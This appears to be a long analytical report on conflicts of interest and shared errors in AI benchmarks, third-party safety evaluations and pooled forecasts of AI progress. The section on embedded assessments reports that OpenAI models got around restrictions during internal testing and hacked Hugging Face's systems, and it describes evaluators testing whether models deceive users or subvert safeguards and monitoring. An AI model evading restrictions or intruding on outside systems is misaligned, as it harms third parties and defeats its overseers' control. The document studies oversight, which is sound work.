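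OpenAI also left Scale, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), though TechRepublic's *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta* attributes the decision to other causes. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, reported a "huge influx of demand" from Scale's customers. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that Scale's former customers may account for part of the increase. Developers who moved to Mercor to keep their plans from Meta were exposed to Mercor's breach nine months after Meta's deal with Scale.

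Scale's benchmarks remained in use. Scale made the coding benchmarks SWE-Bench Pro and SWE Atlas, and it made Humanity's Last Exam with CAIS. The Artificial Analysis index includes a cleaned version of the exam. Scale and CAIS released the exam in January 2025, five months before the deal, so Meta's stake could not have influenced the original questions. SWE Atlas came out in 2026, when Meta already owned almost half of Scale.

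Meta's models lead Mercor's leaderboards for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE Atlas, a test of questions about code. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 57.9% on the exam, compared with 57.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 56.5% on SWE Atlas, 3 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Favouritism could produce such results, but so could chance, because the margins of error are about 2 points on the exam and 9 on SWE Atlas. Muse Wonder also came first on DeepSWE, a coding test made by a different company, Datacurve. There is therefore no good evidence that Scale has favoured Meta, its part-owner.

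### Papers with Code

Meta also owned Papers with Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and listed the best published score on each benchmark. It had 1,500 leaderboards covering more than 1,000 tasks, according to Coursera. Researchers used them to find the best result in a field, and other software could retrieve the scores through a public interface.

Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025, four months after Hugging Face retired the Open LLM Leaderboard. Visitors now land on Hugging Face's Trending Papers, which does not include the old leaderboards, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026). The public interface is also gone, as Codesota's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* notes. Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) reports that the last copy of the data is on GitHub and that nobody updates it.

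The data has therefore survived, but nobody is maintaining it. Even a score that was correct in July 2025 may mislead someone who copies it from the archive as the current record. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the best score was about 75% in the summer of 2025, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores 98.2% on Mercor's leaderboard. The archive also lacks later corrections to benchmarks, such as those to FrontierMath.

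No single site has clearly taken over. Codesota presents itself as a successor, so it has an interest in describing the old site as lost. Niels, who is on Hugging Face's open-source team, is building another, in which AI agents extract scores from papers and generate the leaderboards, and he checks the results himself. The agents could cover many more papers than volunteers could, but if they routinely misread a certain kind of table, the same error could appear in many leaderboards, with only one person to catch it. Most scores in papers also come from the tested method's own developers, so copying them accurately does not make them independent.

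### Effects on a pooled score

Suppose an aggregate score is the plain average of ten tests, three of them from one vendor. If the answers to those three leak and one model gains 10 points on each by training on them, its average rises by 3 points relative to models that did not use the leak.

If a developer buys a data vendor, the existing scores stay the same. The risk comes from later decisions, such as which tasks to add and who can see them early. An aggregator can keep results from before the sale and look more closely at tests the vendor has made or changed since.

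If the vendor closes and the three scores are never updated, the aggregate understates progress. For example, if the best available model improves by 15 points on every test over the next year, but only the seven live scores rise, the average rises by only 10.5 points. A leak elsewhere in the aggregate could hide this shortfall by inflating other scores, so a plausible overall trend does not show that the individual sources are sound.

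## Third-party evaluators and the reports that pool their findings

AI developers let outside organisations check their models and safety practices. These third-party evaluators test, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, whether it deceives its users, and whether the developer's monitoring would detect either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says they are useful because they can confirm a developer's results, add independent methods and supply extra expertise.

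Some rules now require outside evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives examples including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must use qualified independent evaluators, and Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

Developers still do most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, and found that 68% were internal. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared in several developers' system cards.

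### Access on the developer's terms

Evaluators have usually tested models through an API, where they can send prompts and read answers but can't see the developer's internal systems. In 2026 some began working inside the companies, an arrangement called an embedded assessment. Interest in these assessments grew after OpenAI models got around restrictions during internal testing and hacked Hugging Face's systems. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have.

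Charnock and colleagues describe the two earliest embedded assessments. METR carried out a longer one at Anthropic and published it as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny summarised in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of two pilots at OpenAI.

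| Assessment | Evaluators and time | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Covered only some of the systems that monitor AI agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Six days on site | Evaluators could not query the model involved in the hack |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
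| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees tell it |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

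Developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. For its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let the companies decide which non-public evidence it could disclose but gave them no editorial control. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

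Redaction can leave readers with a conclusion they cannot check. Anthropic said it made redactions in METR's autumn report to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of the missing evidence.

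### Payments and donations

Evaluators often avoid taking fees from the developers they assess. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no money from Anthropic for the autumn assessment but received free tokens to use Anthropic's models. Transluce is also unpaid for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

Donations create a less direct tie. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal wealth. Transluce received nothing from AI developers as organisations.

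Employees of two companies that Transluce might evaluate supplied 38% of its revenue. This figure may understate Transluce's dependence on people with a financial interest in AI companies, because it counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. It would exclude an outside investor, or a founder who had left with a large shareholding a month before donating.

Other evaluators have similar donors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits, has received donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder. Its founder, Miles Brundage, said these donors want more accountability. That is plausible, so nobody can assume which way the money would bias an evaluator. Donors may prefer reassuring findings about a company if they own shares in it, or alarming findings if they fear AI.

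### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to the standard, so evaluators helped write the rules by which they call themselves independent.

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 states that the system provider, the company whose AI is under evaluation, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator."

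Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation, and a checklist covers particular conflicts, including whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

Transluce wrote its policy to satisfy section 2.3. At a minimum, it bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. Interests held through a spouse or dependant also count. Transluce itself holds no equity in AI developers. When it publishes findings about a system, it discloses funding from the developer, its immediate competitors and their employees.

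Transluce's policy allows payment, even for an evaluation, if Transluce discloses it and requires the developer to disclose it too. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026. For embedded work, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September, rules out both payment that depends on the findings and any other significant business with the developer.

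The letter also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. Developers could redact a report only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's right to approve METR's June post would not meet this condition. Anthropic's redactions might, because information that helps competitors can count as intellectual property. An evaluator can therefore have the editorial control the letter calls for and still be unable to publish its best evidence.

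### Bak-Coleman's two critiques

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman attacked the Forum's claim to independence in two blog posts. In the first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he argues that the ties between evaluators, AI companies and donors matter more than any individual's conduct. Wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks whether people would trust an oil-industry evaluator with comparable ties to BP and Shell.

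One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was previously its chief operating officer and a founding adviser at Transluce. The Forum's letter supports this example and lists Dattani as a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which, according to The Decoder, also helped fund AVERI. Dattani thus connects three organisations that might otherwise seem separate, though this does not show that he influenced any finding.

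People involved in the Forum's work responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He criticised it in his second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December. His simplest objection is that the employment question covers only current jobs, so it misses someone who left the company last month or has an offer to join it. The journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

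He gives three examples:

| Person | Tie reported by Bak-Coleman | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed evaluator | In talks with Anthropic about a job | METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic |
| Tom Cunningham | Left OpenAI to join METR | METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI |
| Luke Hewitt | Consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card | A Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o |

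The job talks show a gap in the checklist but are weak evidence of concealment. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have volunteered the information while correctly answering "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman says the checklist for the Frontier Risk Report does not mention Cunningham's earlier job. A question about the previous four years and any pending offers would cover all three examples.

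AEF-1's general duty to disclose "potential conflicts of interest" arguably covers recent jobs and job offers, but it leaves each evaluator to decide what counts, which makes disclosures hard to compare. One evaluator may list every staff member who used to work for a developer while another lists none, and the more careful organisation will look more conflicted.

Bak-Coleman next objects that section 2.2 bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its rivals. Section 2.4 would, however, require disclosure of a rival's shareholding. His example is Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* confirms that Goodfire is one of its four assessors, and Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire's announcement that Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. He acknowledges that neither announcement shows whether Anthropic has any control over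 Goodfire.

Goodfire's ties to OpenAI may matter more. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. OpenAI also describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, which Mowshowitz thinks makes the arrangement look like contract work. That work may be useful to OpenAI, but Goodfire's findings are weaker as independent evidence.

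The hardest conflict to fix is the hope of future access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that the developer will not invite it back, and disclosing this incentive does not remove it, as with FrontierMath's funding. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI is an example. The two organizations intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second.

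Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and does too little about relatives, friends and colleagues. AEF-1 does cover shares held by a spouse or dependant. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, an evaluator gives his shares to his sister, who runs the company he is evaluating, and he would not have to disclose this in answer to any question on the checklist.

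### Shared errors among honest evaluators

Evaluators can make the same mistake without anyone being dishonest. They may use similar tests, read the same research, hire from the same small group of people or rely on the same evidence from the developer. Shared donors can also affect which risks they study. If nobody funds work on a kind of failure, every evaluator may miss it.

Access is the easiest of these causes to quantify. Suppose that a serious fault shows up only in certain logs, that there is an 80% chance the developer shares them, and that an evaluator who sees them finds the fault 70% of the time. The table gives the chance that every evaluator misses it:

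| Evaluators | All see the same evidence | Each gets access independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 27% | 19% |
| 4 | 21% | 4% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.03% |

If all the evaluators depend on the same decision about access, adding more evaluators cannot reduce the chance of missing the fault below 20%. In practice, one company decides on everyone's access even if the evaluators negotiate separately, so the middle column is probably more realistic than the right one.

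The calculation also assumes that all the evaluators look for the same fault. OpenAI's four assessors mostly have different tasks. Apollo looks at whether models try to subvert safeguards, METR at misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce at the quality of internal alignment tests, and Goodfire at the models' internal workings. Together they examine more than they would if all four did the same task, but any particular claim may have been checked by only one of them, even if a pooled report lists all four.

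### Whether these ties change findings

No study appears to have compared the findings of AI evaluators that have financial or personal ties to a developer with those of evaluators that do not. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that funding was more concentrated than chance would produce. This is a reason to suspect that evaluators share errors, but it does not show that they do.

Some evaluators have published findings that developers would not have liked. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. METR criticised a staff survey Anthropic had used, partly for its sample size and question framing. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in question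 had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These reviews are good evidence that METR does not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. They cannot rule out a smaller bias, because nobody knows what METR would have written without its free tokens and its need for access. If METR softened a finding or decided not to pursue one, outsiders would probably never know.

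Medicine has much better evidence, because researchers can compare thousands of company-funded studies with others. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, found that manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. For example, if 50% of independent studies reported favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference.

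A company can produce such a difference without fraud by choosing a weak treatment for comparison, measuring outcomes on which its drug does well, or leaving disappointing studies unpublished. AI developers have similar choices when they decide which evaluators to invite, which systems to open and which evidence to redact. But the 27% does not apply directly to AI evaluators, because manufacturers in the medical studies funded or otherwise supported research on their own products, while Transluce's donations came from individual employees. The effect could be much smaller, or larger where developers control most of the evidence.

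### Reports that count one origin twice

Reports that pool evaluations can hide how few sources their evidence comes from. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic drew on about fifteen interviews and on internal data about staffing, computing and AI use, but its main estimate relied on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on this version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

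METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either way, someone who cited both the Epoch index and METR's assessment as evidence of faster progress would be relying on the same method twice, and probably on many of the same benchmarks.

Company scorecards can repeat evidence in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Asked about outside testing in a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British AI safety institutes, and referred readers to its system cards for their findings. A scorecard that gave separate credit for the testing, the system card and the survey answer would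 count one set of tests three times.

METR could also influence a scorecard because it helps companies develop their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. High grades for a company's framework and for its outside testing might then both reflect METR's involvement. Both grades could still be right, but anything METR's approach overlooks could affect both.

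Scorecards can seem to conflict because they measure different things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for third-party replication because the company's framework committed it to working with outsiders only when it considered this necessary and feasible. OpenAI's survey answer described tests that had already taken place. A company can use outside evaluators without committing to use them again, so an average of the two measures would be hard to interpret.

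Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI, is a clearer case of repetition. The 2025 edition reported that three gaps had narrowed: the best model's lead over the tenth-best, closed models' lead over open-weight ones, and American models' lead over Chinese ones. All three comparisons used Chatbot Arena ratings. The last two gaps had both shrunk to 1.7%, probably because DeepSeek-R1 was both the leading Chinese model and the leading open-weight one, so both figures compared the same two models.

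The percentage is also misleading because the Arena's scale starts from an arbitrary 1,000 points. With ratings near 1,380, a 1.7% gap is about 23 points, which means the leader would win 53% of votes. If the scale started from zero, the same gap would be about 6%.

The same edition reported that the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. The second figure was OpenAI's own result for o3, a model the company had announced but not yet released. A reader could easily have taken it for Stanford's measurement.

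### Several evaluators, a clearinghouse or a public body

The Forum's letter recommends that each company embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This would help most if at least two of them examined the same claim separately before sharing their findings. Charnock and colleagues also want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly, and want developers to explain any refusal of access. These measures would expose more individual mistakes, but the developer would still choose the evaluators.

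The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the AI industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Because developers would no longer choose their auditors, an auditor would have less reason to please a developer in the hope of being hired again. The pooled fees could also help small evaluators, which Tech Policy Press describes as at risk of becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess.

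Because developers would join the fee scheme voluntarily, those that expected bad results could stay out, leaving audits to cover mostly the safer companies. Accreditation could also make shared errors more common if it required every auditor to use the same tests. A clearinghouse could reduce this risk by setting minimum standards for competence and access while leaving auditors free to choose their methods.

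If the clearinghouse assigned auditors at random, researchers could also gather the evidence that is now missing by comparing how often auditors with and without ties to AI companies reported serious problems. Detecting an effect as large as the one in medicine would take time, because they would need roughly 200 audits in each group to reliably tell a 50% rate of favourable findings from a 64% rate. They would need fewer audits if two auditors independently assessed each system, because differences between companies would no longer obscure differences between auditors.

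Public evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) do not depend on developers or their employees for money, but they still need access. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not verify that the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance. Public bodies also face political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent US Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so the clearinghouse they propose would oversee private auditors instead of having an agency do the testing.

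A public evaluator would be most useful alongside private ones, because its money and many of its pressures come from different sources. If AISI and a donor-funded evaluator both tested the same safeguard with their own methods, their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement between two evaluators with the same donors. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if they shared methods or staff, and METR lists AISI as a partner. Neither evaluator could find a fault in systems that the developer would not let it see, so a legal right of access would help both more than another source of funding.

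## Forecast aggregates: when many forecasters share one input

Pooled forecasts about future AI models can count one piece of evidence twice, as pooled reports on today's models can. Forecasters often read the same studies, watch the same graphs and check their predictions against the same leaderboard.

### Ways to pool probabilities

Most forecast aggregates use a mean or a median. The forecasting site Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight (Spiro, 2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*). In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so a price of 70 cents means roughly a 70% chance. Traders who bet more money move the price more, and those who have bet well in the past have more money to bet.

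An aggregator can also weight forecasters by their track records. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Extremizing moves the pooled forecast away from 50%. The aggregator converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), averages them, and multiplies the result by a factor a that is greater than 1:

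pooled log-odds = a × average log-odds

With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84.5%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this can help. Random error tends to pull an average towards 50%, because someone who believes 95% has more room to err downwards than upwards. Forecasters are also cautious because each knows only part of the evidence, while the group knows more.

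*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) treats each forecaster as seeing part of a common pool of information. The less these parts overlap, the more the aggregator should extremize.

### Five forecasts of 70%

Suppose five forecasters start from even odds, look at some evidence, and each say 70%. Each forecaster's evidence has then multiplied the odds by 7/3. If the five pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer, the combined odds are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is 98.6%. If all five read the same report, there is only one piece of evidence and the combined forecast should stay at 70%. The five forecasts are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only those numbers can't give the right result in both.

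If the five forecasters relied on two, three or four equally strong reports, the answer lies in between:

| Separate reports behind the five forecasts | Correct pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 84.5% |
| 3 | 92.7% |
| 4 | 96.7% |
| 5 | 98.6% |

Here the right value of a is the number of separate reports. If an aggregator fits a to past questions, the value will suit the usual amount of overlap and be too high for a question on which everyone relied on one source. Under a logarithmic score, the kind Metaculus uses, forecasting 98.6% when the evidence supports 70% loses on average 2.3 times as many points as forecasting 70% when the evidence supports 98.6%.

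Ordinary extremizing also assumes that forecasters started from 50%. If five forecasters start from 10% and each moves to 20% on independent evidence, their combined evidence supports a forecast of about 86%. Extremizing would instead push the pooled forecast down from 20% towards zero.

When forecasters read the same information, their individual forecasts can become more accurate while the group's forecast becomes less accurate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2016) tracked what users of Estimize, a site for predicting company earnings, looked at before they made a forecast. Users who viewed more public information gave less weight to what they knew privately. Their own forecasts improved, but the consensus got worse because it lost some of that private knowledge.

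### Asking forecasters to predict one another

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose asking each person for their own answer and a prediction of the average answer everyone else will give. They call their method of combining the two numbers pivoting.

The second number can distinguish the two cases above. Suppose each forecaster's evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. A forecaster whose evidence points to yes expects another person's independent evidence to point to yes with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The other person will say 70% with probability 0.58 and 30% with probability 0.42, for an expected answer of 53%. A forecaster who knows that everyone read the same report will expect the others to say 70%.

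The simplest version, minimal pivoting, adds the difference to the average:

pooled forecast = average forecast + (average forecast − average prediction of the others)

This gives 70 + (70 − 53), or 87%, when the evidence is independent, but the result stays at 70% when there is one shared report. The 87% is still well short of 98.6%, but closer than the plain average.

Pivoting can correct more fully when people estimate a quantity. In one of Palley and Soll's models, each person sees a shared signal and a private one. Suppose forecasters are predicting next year's best score on a test. A public report points to 60, their private evidence averages 80, and they weight the two equally, so their forecasts average 70. Each forecaster expects the others' private evidence to match their own best estimate, so their predictions of one another average 65. Minimal pivoting adds the 5-point difference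 to the average forecast, giving 75. Dividing the difference by the weight on private evidence (one half) before adding it gives 80, which removes the public report's excess influence.

In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley reports three experiments, one in a controlled setting and two with real-world forecasts. Overall, minimal pivoting could significantly outperform the plain average.

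Pivoting relies on forecasters knowing what information they share. If five people read five articles without realising that all were based on one report, each might expect the others' forecasts to average 53%. Pivoting would then raise the forecast to 87%, although the evidence supports only 70%.

### Teams of bots

AI forecasters are now close to the best human ones. Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots, usually language models combined with software that finds relevant news, compete with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the best bots' team against the professionals' team, where zero means equal accuracy:

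| Tournament | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was well within the range of chance (p = 0.935). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using a separate benchmark.

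The summer score of −0.26 came from a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so choosing an aggregate by its number of forecasters would have meant choosing the worse team. This gap does not measure the harm from correlation, because many of the additional bots were probably less accurate.

Spiro gave 568 Metaculus questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the effective-number formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters, although Spiro gives about 1.3. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

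The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. If one forecaster answered every question with 50% and another with 40%, their errors would be perfectly correlated, since only the outcome varies. If forecasters with independent evidence each said 70% when their evidence pointed to yes and 30% when it pointed to no, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.84. By the formula, five of them would be equivalent to 1.15 forecasters. That figure reflects how little a plain average improves with more of these forecasters, but multiplying their odds would still use the evidence from all five. Spiro's comparison with human correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 is therefore fair only if those figures come from similar yes-or-no questions.

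Spiro's stronger evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts still leaves a bias of 11 points.

Human forecasters who consult these models could pick up the same bias. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Human forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but this may be because they were moving towards the true outcome. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, so the question remains open.

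Newer models also tend to make similar forecasts. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller model they had trained for forecasting. Using 113 Metaculus questions, they scored every mix of five forecasts from these models, with at most three from any one model. The best mix had two forecasts from their own model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

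Grok was only the third most accurate model by itself, but excluding it cost the team 1.7 points per question. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini cost less than 0.1, because they made such similar forecasts that one could largely replace the other. An identity for squared error shows why disagreement helps:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

If two forecasters say 60% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors average 0.10. Their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. Adding a model whose forecasts differ from the others therefore helps only if it is accurate enough.

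Aitchison and colleagues used the same questions to choose the teams and to score them, and did not calculate margins of error, so Grok's exact contribution is uncertain. They also collected background information in advance and put it into fixed prompts, so some of the similarity may come from the models reading the same material. Asking models separately doesn't make their answers independent. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), language models that had no contact with each other still agreed on trading signals.

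### Forecasts that use METR's time horizons

Human forecasters of AI progress also have a prominent input in common. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says researchers, engineers and journalists widely share METR's graph of these time horizons. It quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter greatly.

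Forecasts that mention METR do not all depend on time horizons to the same extent:

| Forecast | What it takes from METR | Effect of an error in the time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Time horizons help set the date for automated coding | Moves the date |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Time horizons are one of three methods | Moves part of the weighted forecast |
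| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving | Does not affect the new estimate directly |
| Ho and colleagues, capability in 2028 | Nothing for the capability score, time horizons for its translation into task length | Changes only the translation |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. They had switched to a new version of METR's measurements and added results for three new models. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened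 his to 4.5.

Such dates are more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than to a uniform error in the measured horizons. Suppose a model's horizon is 10 hours and automated coding requires 2,000 hours, about a working year. The horizon must double 7.6 times, which takes 42 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 31 months at 4. If METR had measured every horizon as twice its true length, correcting the error would delay the date by only one doubling, or 4 to 5.5 months. The project's own model is more complicated because it allows growth to speed up.

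Measuring long tasks can introduce both kinds of error. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's time horizons in November and warn in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Suppose these estimates are twice as long as they should be, and only the newest models can do the tasks. A horizon of 5 hours that has doubled every 4 months over the past year would look like 10 hours, doubling every 3 months. Forecasters extending that trend would expect it to reach 2,000 hours in 23 months instead of 35.

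Time horizons also mostly reflect tasks whose answers are easy to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast that extends the time-horizon trend to all AI research assumes progress will carry over to work that is harder to check.

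Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to automated coding. In August they added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging.

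The agreement is limited evidence because the three methods share a model. Each method estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) automated coding will need, and the shared model predicts when that much will be available. An error in that model would affect all three dates. The programmer method also draws on an earlier METR study and on surveys of Anthropic's staff.

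In November the group changed its forecast again, this time because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect an AI researcher better than the best humans in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's speed-up as 1.5 to 2.8 times, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about question difficulty.

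METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast overall, which is METR's main estimate, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. If the overall figure is 1.1, AI's effect would be 1.08, and if it is 2.9, AI's effect would be 2.5. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, many others reconsidered their forecasts because of the same report. Mowshowitz names the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano among the most prominent. Updating on new evidence is reasonable, but if ten forecasters move their dates forward after reading one report, an aggregator has one new piece of evidence, not ten.

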